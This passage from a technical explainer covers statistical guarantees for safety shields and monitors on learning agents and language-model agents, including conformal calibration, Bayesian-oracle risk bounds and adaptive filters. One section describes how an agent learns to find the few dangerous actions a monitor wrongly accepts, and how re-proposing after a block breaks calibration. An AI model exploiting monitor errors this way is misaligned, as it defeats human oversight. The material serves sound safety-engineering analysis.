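Counting doesn't work for a quantity such as speed, because the system never returns to exactly the same state. The designers have to assume that similar states behave similarly. A Gaussian process expresses this assumption through a kernel, a function that specifies how strongly the values at two points are correlated. For any new input $z$, the Gaussian process gives a prediction $\mu(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$, which is small near the data and large far from it.

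Take a quantity whose standard deviation is 1 before any measurement. After one measurement with noise variance $s^2$, the variance at a point with correlation $r$ falls to

$$\sigma^2 = 1 - \frac{r^2}{1 + s^2}.$$

With $s^2 = 0.1$, the standard deviation drops to 0.51 at a nearby point with $r = 0.9$, but only to 0.995 at a distant one with $r = 0.1$.

The check then uses a bound of the form

$$|f(z) - \mu_n(z)| \leq \beta_n\,\sigma_n(z),$$

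where $f$ is the true function and $n$ counts the episodes so far. (This $\beta_n$ is a multiplier and has nothing to do with the risk $\beta(s)$ above.) Suppose a Gaussian process predicts that the robot brakes at 2.3 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the multiplier is 3. The check can count on 2.0 m/s², and the robot needs 1.0 m to stop from 2 m/s. On a floor with fewer measurements, the standard deviation might be 0.3. The check could then count on only 1.4 m/s² and would require 1.43 m.

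*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses this bound to keep an agent safe while it explores. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the bound holds for all inputs and all episodes at once, under these assumptions:

- The true function belongs to the family of functions that the kernel can represent, and its norm, a measure of how sharply it varies, is at most a known number.
- The noise is independent and Gaussian, with the same variance everywhere.
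- The system's response and the costs change only gradually, at a limited rate.
- The designers already have at least one safe policy to start from.

Before each episode, the algorithm considers every model that fits all the bounds so far and calculates a policy's expected cost under the worst of these models. If that cost is within the budget, the policy is safe to try, and so are policies close enough to it. Among the safe policies, the algorithm picks one that leads through states where the model is most uncertain. Data from those states narrow the bounds, and more policies then qualify as safe.

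The estimated bounds depend heavily on the kernel. If an oil patch begins just beyond the last dry measurement, a smooth kernel gives a small standard deviation there, and the data contain no sign of the error. Schoellig and colleagues list the kernel, the prior mean and the noise model as knowledge that designers must supply for a Gaussian process. For neural networks, they mention only "possibly" having uncertainty estimates, which come from approximate methods. One version of ActSafe uses neural networks to learn from images. It caused significantly fewer violations than other methods in simulated tasks, but the theorem covers it only if the networks' uncertainty estimates are as reliable as the theory requires.

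### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no kernel and no assumption about the shape of the errors. It works with any model, however crude. The designers collect $n$ new cases that the model hasn't trained on and record how wrong its prediction was in each. They sort these errors and use as their limit the one in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest, where $\alpha$ is the permitted share of misses. The next error will be at or below this limit with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$.

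Suppose nine test stops ended 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 7 and 12 cm beyond the predicted point. For a level of 80%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the limit is the eighth-smallest error, 7 cm, which the robot should add to every predicted stopping distance. For 90%, the limit is 12 cm. For 95%, the position rounds up to 10, but there are only nine errors, so the method gives no finite limit. To get a finite limit, designers need at least $1/\alpha - 1$ cases, which is 99 for a level of 99% and almost a million for one miss in a million.

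The proof relies only on symmetry. If the next stop comes from the same conditions as the nine tests, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is no larger than the eighth smallest of the nine test errors.

This probability is an average over both situations and test sets. If a fifth of all stops are on wet floors, a 90% limit might hold for every stop on dry floors but only half of those on wet floors. Because coverage also varies between test sets, a limit set at the largest error in nine tests has a 13% chance of covering less than 80% of future stops.

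The symmetry disappears if the check changes what happens next. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, concludes that conformal calibration gives a valid guarantee for checks on language-model agents' actions as long as the proposed actions come from a fixed distribution, though sometimes a check can meet the guarantee only by blocking everything. But after a block, the agent will usually propose something else, and the calibration data contain no such second attempts. Records of the agent running without the check may therefore not show how the two will behave together.

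### Weighing rival theories

All the intervals and error bars above assume a particular kind of model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) start from a list of competing theories about the world and ask how a check can limit the risk without knowing which theory is true. Each theory has a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior probability as observations come in. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

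| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior as a share of the total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| B | 8% | 2% | 0.082 |
| C | 2% | 60% | 0.020 |

The average risk in this example, weighted by the posteriors, is 1.45%. A check with a threshold of 5% would approve the action, even though its risk is 60% if theory C is true. The cautious alternative uses the highest risk given by any plausible theory. To find the plausible theories, the method ranks them all from most to least probable and keeps those whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the running total, which is the last column of the table. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it keeps A and B and estimates the risk at 2%. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it also keeps C, so the estimate rises to 60% and the check rejects the action.

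The theorem applies if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the highest risk among the plausible theories is then at least as high as the true risk, for every action and at every moment. The argument has three steps:

1. Let $W_t$ be 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory after $t$ observations. If the true theory generates the observations, $W_t$ doesn't rise on average.
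2. A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. So, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior.
3. That is more than $\alpha$, and the running total is never more than 1. The true theory therefore always stays on the list, and the highest risk on the list can't be lower than its own.

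The observations don't have to be independent, which suits an agent whose actions affect what it sees. A simpler version for independent data uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and risk. This version becomes valid after enough observations, but the theorem doesn't give the number needed.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game with ten possible actions and up to 25 steps. The agent earned rewards, but a reward above a certain level counted as an explosion and ended the game. The check rarely blocked an action when $\alpha$ was close to 1, and explosions were frequent, but it blocked almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to 0. At values in between, it did about as well as a check based on the average risk.

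There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so the theorem guarantees 95% confidence only if $\alpha$ is below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is at the overcautious end of this range. At larger values of $\alpha$, the limit was still correct much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly because it overestimated the risk of fairly safe actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the limit was usually too low.

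### Replies to the Bayesian bound

The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list, that the list is countable, and that the system can calculate the posteriors and the probability of harm. In a 2024 forum post, also titled *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent?*, Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the paper, expected readers to consider obtaining such a system the hard part, and he agreed. He described the aim as a safety case that contains proofs, which is weaker than a formal proof of safety.

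*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a later forum reply, focuses on the first assumption. It argues that the bound guarantees nothing if the true theory is missing from the list, and that checking whether the list contains an adequate theory of an open-ended world amounts to the original safety problem. This seems right for any list that people could write down. A very broad list would make the assumption easier to accept, but each theory on it would have a tiny prior. If the true theory's prior were $2^{-100}$, $\alpha$ would have to be even smaller, and the check would have to account for nearly every alarming theory unless the data had almost ruled it out.

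Bengio's group has since developed the idea into a proposal called Scientist AI, a system trained only to predict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it to check other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that an action causes harm, taking into account several plausible readings of the safety rules, and block the action if that probability is too high. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the predictor itself is unlikely to learn to understate risks in a coordinated way if training never rewards a prediction for its consequences.

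The check in this version compares the log-odds of harm with and without the action. For example, an action that raises the risk from 0.1% to 1% raises the log-odds by 2.3. The guarantee is relative to the Bayesian posterior. According to the paper, its theorems don't establish whether the data are good enough for the posterior to reflect the real hazards.

Tests show that existing language models are far from ideal predictors. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested a safety check that used predictions of what each of an agent's actions would lead to. Relying more heavily on the predictions didn't steadily improve safety. Using them to restrict the agent's actions sometimes helped, but the benefit varied between models and environments. The checks could also reduce the number of completed tasks and require much more computation.

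### Confidence per decision and per run

A 95% guarantee can apply to one decision or to everything the system ever does. The robust shield, the Gaussian-process bound and the Bayesian bound give guarantees that cover every decision, because a single event, such as all the intervals being correct, makes every later decision sound. Basic conformal prediction gives a guarantee for only one decision, as do checks that make a fresh estimate each time, such as Goodall and Belardinelli's, which simulates new futures before every action.

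Suppose a system makes a million decisions, and each relies on a new estimate that is wrong with a probability of one in a million, independently of the others. The probability that at least one is wrong is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%.$$

At 95% confidence per decision, 14 decisions are enough to make at least one wrong estimate more likely than not. A wrong estimate may not cause an accident, since the agent may never propose the action the check misjudged, but the guarantee no longer holds for the run.

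To be 99% sure that every estimate in a run of a million decisions holds, designers can allow each estimate an error probability of one in 100 million. A check that simulates futures needs only 32% more of them at this level than at one in a million, because the number grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the error probability. Conformal prediction would need about 100 times as many test cases for the same change. It works better if designers treat a whole run as one case and record its largest error. With 99 test runs, the 95th smallest of these errors is a limit that holds throughout the next run with a probability of at least 95%.

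If the designers don't know how many decisions the system will make, they can give decision number $k$ an error probability of $\delta/(k(k+1))$. These probabilities add up to at most $\delta$ however long the system runs.

The Clopper-Pearson interval assumes that the number of trials is fixed in advance. If a team recalculates it after every trial and stops as soon as the result looks good enough, each check adds another chance to be wrong, so the real confidence is below 95%. The Gaussian-process and Bayesian bounds allow for repeated checking because they hold at all times simultaneously.

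Errors in a shared estimate don't average out across robots. If 1,000 robots use the same table, built with 95% confidence, there is up to a 5% chance that all 1,000 have a faulty shield.

Even with a perfect estimate, the agent still faces whatever risk the check allows. In the exploding game, Bengio and colleagues included a check that used the true probabilities. The agent still failed often when the check allowed risks of up to 10% per step, which can add up to a 93% chance of failure over 25 steps. To keep the risk for a whole game at 10%, the check could allow only about 0.4% per step.

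## What remains of the guarantee when the estimates are wrong

Any of these bounds can be wrong, either because the data were unrepresentative or because an assumption was false. Suppose the robot's designers assume a deceleration of 2 m/s², but the brakes manage only 1.6 m/s². From 2 m/s the robot then needs 1.25 m to stop, so it should keep its speed for another 0.1 s only if at least 1.45 m remain. The monitor uses the designers' figure, so it allows this with only 1.2 m remaining. The robot has 1.0 m left when it starts braking, and it hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s.

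The induction fails at the step that assumes the fallback, full braking, keeps the spare distance $d - v^2/4$ constant. With the weaker brakes, the spare distance shrinks by 20 cm for every metre travelled, so the robot leaves the safe set even though it follows the check.

Small errors in the braking estimate can have disproportionately large effects. If the robot starts braking at the last moment that the estimate $\hat b$ allows, but its true deceleration is only $b$, it hits the wall at a speed of $v\sqrt{1 - b/\hat b}$, where $v$ is its speed when it starts braking. It hits at 45% of that speed if the brakes are 20% weaker than estimated, and at 10% if they are only 1% weaker.

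A cautious estimate of 1.5 m/s² would prevent the crash, but the monitor would require 1.53 m for stopping, which is 8 cm more than the weak brakes need and 33 cm more than good brakes do. The extra distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 4 m/s it would be 1.33 m for a robot with good brakes. In a corridor where the robot can see only 1.2 m ahead, it would have to slow down to about 1.75 m/s.

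A low estimate is the safe choice here because the robot only has to brake. But in Sahin and colleagues' simulations of the electric car, a friction estimate that was too low caused about as many violations as one that was too high.

### Errors in probabilities

When a shield works with probabilities, an error in the model changes the risk of failure. Let $\eta$ be the largest total variation distance between the model's next-state distribution and the true one, for any state and action. We can bound the effect over $T$ steps by comparing the real system with an imaginary copy that follows the model:

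1. Both start in the same state, with the same agent and the same check.
2. As long as their histories are identical, both take the same action. We can then draw their next states jointly, in such a way that the two differ with a probability of at most $\eta$. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) lists this among the standard facts about total variation distance.
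3. The histories are therefore still identical after $T$ steps with a probability of at least $(1-\eta)^T$.
4. If they are identical, either both systems have failed or neither has. Their probabilities of failure can differ only by the probability that the histories have separated:

$$|p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{model}}| \;\leq\; 1 - (1-\eta)^T \;\leq\; T\eta.$$

With $\eta = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the difference can be as large as 10 percentage points, so a modelled risk of 5% guarantees only that the true risk is at most 15%. Even if a stricter shield brought the modelled risk down to zero, the bound would still be 10%. To reduce this allowance from 10 percentage points to 1, the designers would need a model with an error of at most 0.0001 per step.

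The simple bound $T\eta$ becomes useless in long runs. With $\eta = 0.001$, it reaches 100% after 1,000 steps, while $1-(1-\eta)^T$ gives 63%. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that linear bounds of this kind in effect let the misplaced probability exceed 100%. They also give a two-state example in which the errors do as much damage as the tighter bound allows. One system stays in its good state forever, while the other leaves it with probability $\eta$ at every step and never returns.

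Most systems do better than this example. The bound uses the largest error anywhere, even if the system rarely visits the states where that error occurs. The error may also be irrelevant to safety, or it may make the model too pessimistic. A robot that slides further than predicted can often still brake harder at the next step.

Total variation distance also does not depend on how far apart two outcomes are. If the model predicts that the robot will stop after exactly 1.000 m and it stops after 1.001 m, the distance is 1, the largest possible value, although the prediction was off by a millimetre.

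### Barrier functions with a margin

For continuous systems, it is more useful to treat the estimation error as a disturbance, as Schoellig and colleagues do, and limit its effect on the system.

Suppose a drone can set its velocity directly and must not cross a line. The filter enforces $dh/dt \geq -\gamma h$, where $h$ is the drone's distance from the line, negative beyond it, and $\gamma = 1$ per second. Wind that the model leaves out pushes the drone towards the line at 0.1 m/s. At the line, the filter allows the drone to hover, so the wind carries it across. Beyond the line, $h$ is negative, so the filter requires a velocity back towards the permitted side. At 10 cm past the line, that velocity is 0.1 m/s, which cancels the wind, and the drone goes no further.

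In general, if the error can lower $dh/dt$ by at most $\epsilon$, the system satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\gamma h - \epsilon.$$

When $h = -\epsilon/\gamma$, the right-hand side is zero, so $h$ can't fall any further and the system stays in the larger set where $h \geq -\epsilon/\gamma$. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) introduced barrier functions with this property. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) defines the larger set so that it grows with the disturbance and equals the original set when the disturbance is zero.

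The designers can restore the original set by making the filter enforce $dh/dt \geq -\gamma h + \epsilon$ in the model, so that the real system satisfies the ordinary condition. For the drone, this has the same effect as moving the line inwards by 10 cm. A larger $\gamma$ also reduces the excursion, but it lets the drone approach the line faster, which is dangerous if the filter checks the condition too rarely.

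The margin can vary with the system's state. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) makes it depend on $h$, so the filter can be strict near the boundary and more relaxed far inside it. If the method's setting stays fixed, the possible excursion grows with the square of the disturbance, so doubling the disturbance can push the system four times as far out.

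All of this requires the agent to have spare control authority. The drone can fly against the wind, but the braking robot is already braking fully at the edge of its safe set, so a filter cannot make it brake harder. Its safety margin has to be built into the braking estimate instead.

The designers also need a value for $\epsilon$, and choosing a very large one does not solve the problem. Hsu and colleagues point out that some disturbance can always account for whatever happened. In the extreme case, the disturbance could produce any next state, and nothing could pass a check.

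### Error bars that are too narrow

Gaussian processes supply such a limit automatically, in the form $|f - \mu| \leq \beta\sigma$, but it is only as reliable as the multiplier $\beta$. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) examines this dependence on $\beta$ in SafeOpt, a method for tuning a machine while it runs. SafeOpt searches for the best setting by trying one after another, limiting itself to those whose performance should stay above a safety threshold even at the lower end of the error bar.

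A valid multiplier is

$$\beta = B + \frac{R}{s}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\det(I + K/s^2)}{\delta}}.$$

$B$ is an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how sharply it varies. $R$ limits the size of the noise, $s^2$ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes, $K$ contains the correlations between the measured settings, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of error. But every implementation that Fiedler and colleagues knew of used a rule of thumb, such as $\beta = 2$, 3 or 4, instead of the formula. For a function with a norm of 10, $B$ must be at least 10, and the formula adds an allowance for noise to that.

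They first tested the rule $\beta = 2$ on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, using 10,000 simulated data sets for each. On average, the true function went outside the error bars at one or more points in 27% of the data sets. This rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, so the rule must have worked well for some functions and failed most of the time for others. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, with $\delta = 0.01$ wherever they used the formula.

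| Multiplier | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula, norm understated as 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Formula, true norm | 0 |

With the understated norm, more than 1,300 runs in 10,000 were unsafe, although the formula was supposed to guarantee at most 100. The researchers knew the true norm only because they had constructed the function themselves. For a real machine, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) finds that there is currently no way to derive a limit on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge.

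Choosing a very high limit on the norm doesn't solve this, because the error bars may become so wide that SafeOpt can't find any new setting to try, and nobody knows which value would count as high. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm from data instead, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) does so with a proof that the resulting algorithm is safe. Any such estimate still relies on an assumption about the parts of the function that nobody has measured.

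Fiedler and colleagues replace the norm with two numbers that engineers can interpret more easily, a limit $L$ on how fast performance changes between settings and a limit $E$ on the noise. If a trial measured performance $y$, any setting within a distance of $(y - E - \text{threshold})/L$ is safe. For example, with a measurement of 8, a threshold of 5, $E = 0.5$ and $L = 2$, the next trial may be up to 1.25 units away. This guarantee involves no probabilities and doesn't depend on the Gaussian process, which only chooses the most promising of the safe settings. It fails if performance drops faster than $L$ allows, but an engineer is more likely to recognise an implausible rate of change than an implausible norm.

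### Conditions that change after calibration

Even valid error bars apply only to the conditions the data came from. The intervals of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, for instance, can be correct at first but wrong after a change in the environment, such as a newly waxed floor. The effect can be large. Tomashevskiy's driving shield lost most of its benefit in the merging task when traffic changed the most.

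The check may give no sign that anything has changed. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a model on images from 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. They tested two existing filters designed to handle model errors, and the car hit an obstacle when using either one.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter that has several neural networks predict the next state and treats a state as dangerous if they disagree too much. In the slippery zone, the networks continued to agree even though they were all wrong. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter that compares the estimated safety of an action with a revised estimate one step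 later. The difference stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up, because both estimates depended on a model trained without data from the slippery zone. Neither filter compared the model's predictions with what the car did.

Adjusting a check can also invalidate its calibration. If designers measure a filter's errors over whole runs and then widen its margins to cover them, the new margins change which states the system visits, and the measured errors may no longer apply. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a paper on adaptive cruise control, therefore requires a frozen filter for this kind of calibration. If the filter changes, designers have to calibrate again or find another bound.

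*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) avoids the problem of wrong estimates by testing the agent and the filter together, on complete runs under the intended conditions. If none of 500 runs fails, its formula gives 95% confidence that at least 99.4% of future runs will be safe. But this result applies only to the agent and filter that were tested, so an agent that keeps learning would need a new test after every update.

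### Agents that find the monitor's mistakes

Learning can also steer an agent towards a monitor's mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous shortcuts that save time, and the monitor wrongly accepts ten of them. An agent that tries shortcuts at random gets past the monitor 1% of the time. An agent that learns from reward discovers which ten work and takes one of them on every trip. The monitor hasn't changed, but the 1% error rate from its tests no longer describes how it performs.

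A monitor that is right only on average can be wrong in particular states, and a learning agent may find those states. An exact shield has no such errors, so its proof holds even for a malicious agent. The same is true of a bound that is correct for all states at once.

The available experiments test this indirectly. Seo and colleagues studied filters whose fallback learns entirely inside a learned model by searching for actions that the model rates as safe. This search can exploit the model's mistakes, just as an agent could exploit a monitor's. In one simple example, the model's training data never showed a car entering a forbidden region. The model predicted that a car in the region would jump to a safe place outside it, so training could count driving in as an escape.

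Seo and colleagues then tested their remedy, which treats unfamiliar states as failures, on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. They ran each version from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Ordinary learned filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Filter that avoids unfamiliar states | 72% | 20% | 8% |
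| Same, with a cruder measure of unfamiliarity | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The ordinary filter overestimated the safety of unfamiliar actions. A filter that also avoided those actions removed about a third of the failures the ordinary one had let through, but it intervened about five times as often. With the cruder measure, the robot completed fewer tasks than with no filter. The arm's policy had finished training before the researchers added the filter, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse the failures would become if the agent learned against the filter.

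An agent can also make a fallback fail without looking for its weaknesses. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes a run in which a simulated cart balancing a pole switched to its safety policy before anything had gone wrong, but still failed. The main policy, pursuing other goals, had led the cart into states that the safety policy had rarely visited in training. Nakamura and colleagues describe the same gap in learned safety values. A cautious policy may never grasp the bag during training, so the filter learns little about what happens when the robot drags it along the table.

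Designers can retrain the monitor or the safety policy on the states the agent reaches. But if the agent is still learning, it may then reach states where they make other mistakes. It is easier to stop the agent's learning first and test the final agent, monitor and safety policy together.

### Recalibrating during operation

A check can also adjust its margin while it runs. In adaptive conformal inference, it records how wrong each prediction was and sets the next margin so that a share $\alpha_t$ of the past errors exceed it. After every step it updates this share:

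$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target share of misses, $\lambda$ is a step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. Huriot and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$ in experiments, as did Cao and Bansal. With these values, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the margin, and an error within the margin raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. These changes balance out when one prediction in five is a miss.

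This works even if conditions change constantly. When $\alpha_t$ falls to 0, the margin becomes infinite and the next prediction can't miss. When it reaches 1, the next prediction counts as a miss. So $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\lambda$ and $1+\lambda$. Adding up all the updates then shows that

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \leq \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

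If $\alpha_1$ is also 0.2, the right-hand side is $17/T$, so up to 37% of predictions may have been misses after 100 steps, and up to 21.7% after 1,000 steps.

Huriot and colleagues compared their adaptive filter with a fixed-threshold filter on a simulated car whose speed and steering could vary randomly. The table shows the average number of steps rated unsafe in a run of about 600 steps.

| Conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive |
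|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The adaptive filter did better throughout, though only slightly when both speed and steering varied. However, steps counted as unsafe based on the learned safety value, so the table doesn't show how often the car hit something.

Cao and Bansal apply the same update to a different error, the distance between the predicted state and the state inferred from the next camera image. Their filter uses the lowest safety value among all states within the resulting margin of its prediction. When the simulated car entered the slippery zone, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

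Seo and colleagues also tested their filter on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the filters received images ten steps (two-thirds of a second) late, the best earlier filter rescued half as many otherwise failing runs as the new one. The new filter also prevented many failures when the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, because it detected that the movement was unfamiliar. It took about 40 ms per step, compared with 17 to 18 ms for the others.

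The guarantee is much weaker than these results. For the real arm, the theorem guarantees with only 75% confidence that the error exceeds the margin in at most 45% of steps, plus $17/T$. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts to intervene. Cao and Bansal state that their method provides no formal guarantee of safety.

### Why a good average doesn't protect a decision

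A check could meet a target miss rate of 20% exactly by using an infinite margin for four of every five decisions and no margin for the fifth. Adaptive conformal inference is less crude, but its guarantee still allows misses to cluster where they do the most harm. Suppose a car makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them during ten brief encounters with an obstacle. The check could miss on all 50, and on 150 of the harmless decisions, and still meet the target exactly.

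A stricter target helps only in the long run. With a target of 0.1% and the same step size, the bound allows an excess of about $21/T$, which takes 21,000 decisions to shrink to 0.1%. The method also corrects itself only after a miss, and the braking robot may crash on its first one.

Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee "soft" for related reasons. It limits how often an estimate is too optimistic but doesn't certify that the policy that takes over is safe. Recalibration is most useful when errors become visible well before they are dangerous, as they did when the car entered the slippery zone some distance from the obstacle.

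### Testing the assumptions during operation

Designers can combine a margin with an alarm that goes off before the margin is used up. Suppose the robot assumes a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² when it plans, but stops for inspection if it measures less than 1.8. When its brakes wear down to 1.6, the next hard stop triggers the alarm, and the robot still stops before the wall. If it also planned with 1.8, the same stop could end in a collision at 0.67 m/s. The gap between the two values allows the robot to detect the fault safely, provided that the brakes don't get much worse between hard stops.

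However, the alarm can only detect an error if the robot takes relevant measurements. While the robot drives at constant speed, its predictions can be perfect even if its brakes have failed. Designers can have it test the brakes regularly in open space, which takes a little time but provides the missing evidence before the robot has to brake for an obstacle.

The fallback must also work when the assumption has failed. In Cao and Bansal's simulated task with a robot arm, Seo and colleagues' filter often classified the situation as unfamiliar and switched to its fallback. The fallback frequently moved the arm into other unfamiliar states from which it couldn't recover, and the robot stalled. This filter had the fewest failures when the researchers disturbed the model, but it left many tasks unfinished. Seo and colleagues assume that the system starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown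 disturbances occur, and they recommend a separate monitor to detect when the whole system has become unreliable.

A robot on an open floor can respond to such an alarm by standing still, which doesn't depend on the braking estimate. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent, so its designers need a second fallback that relies on different assumptions from the first.
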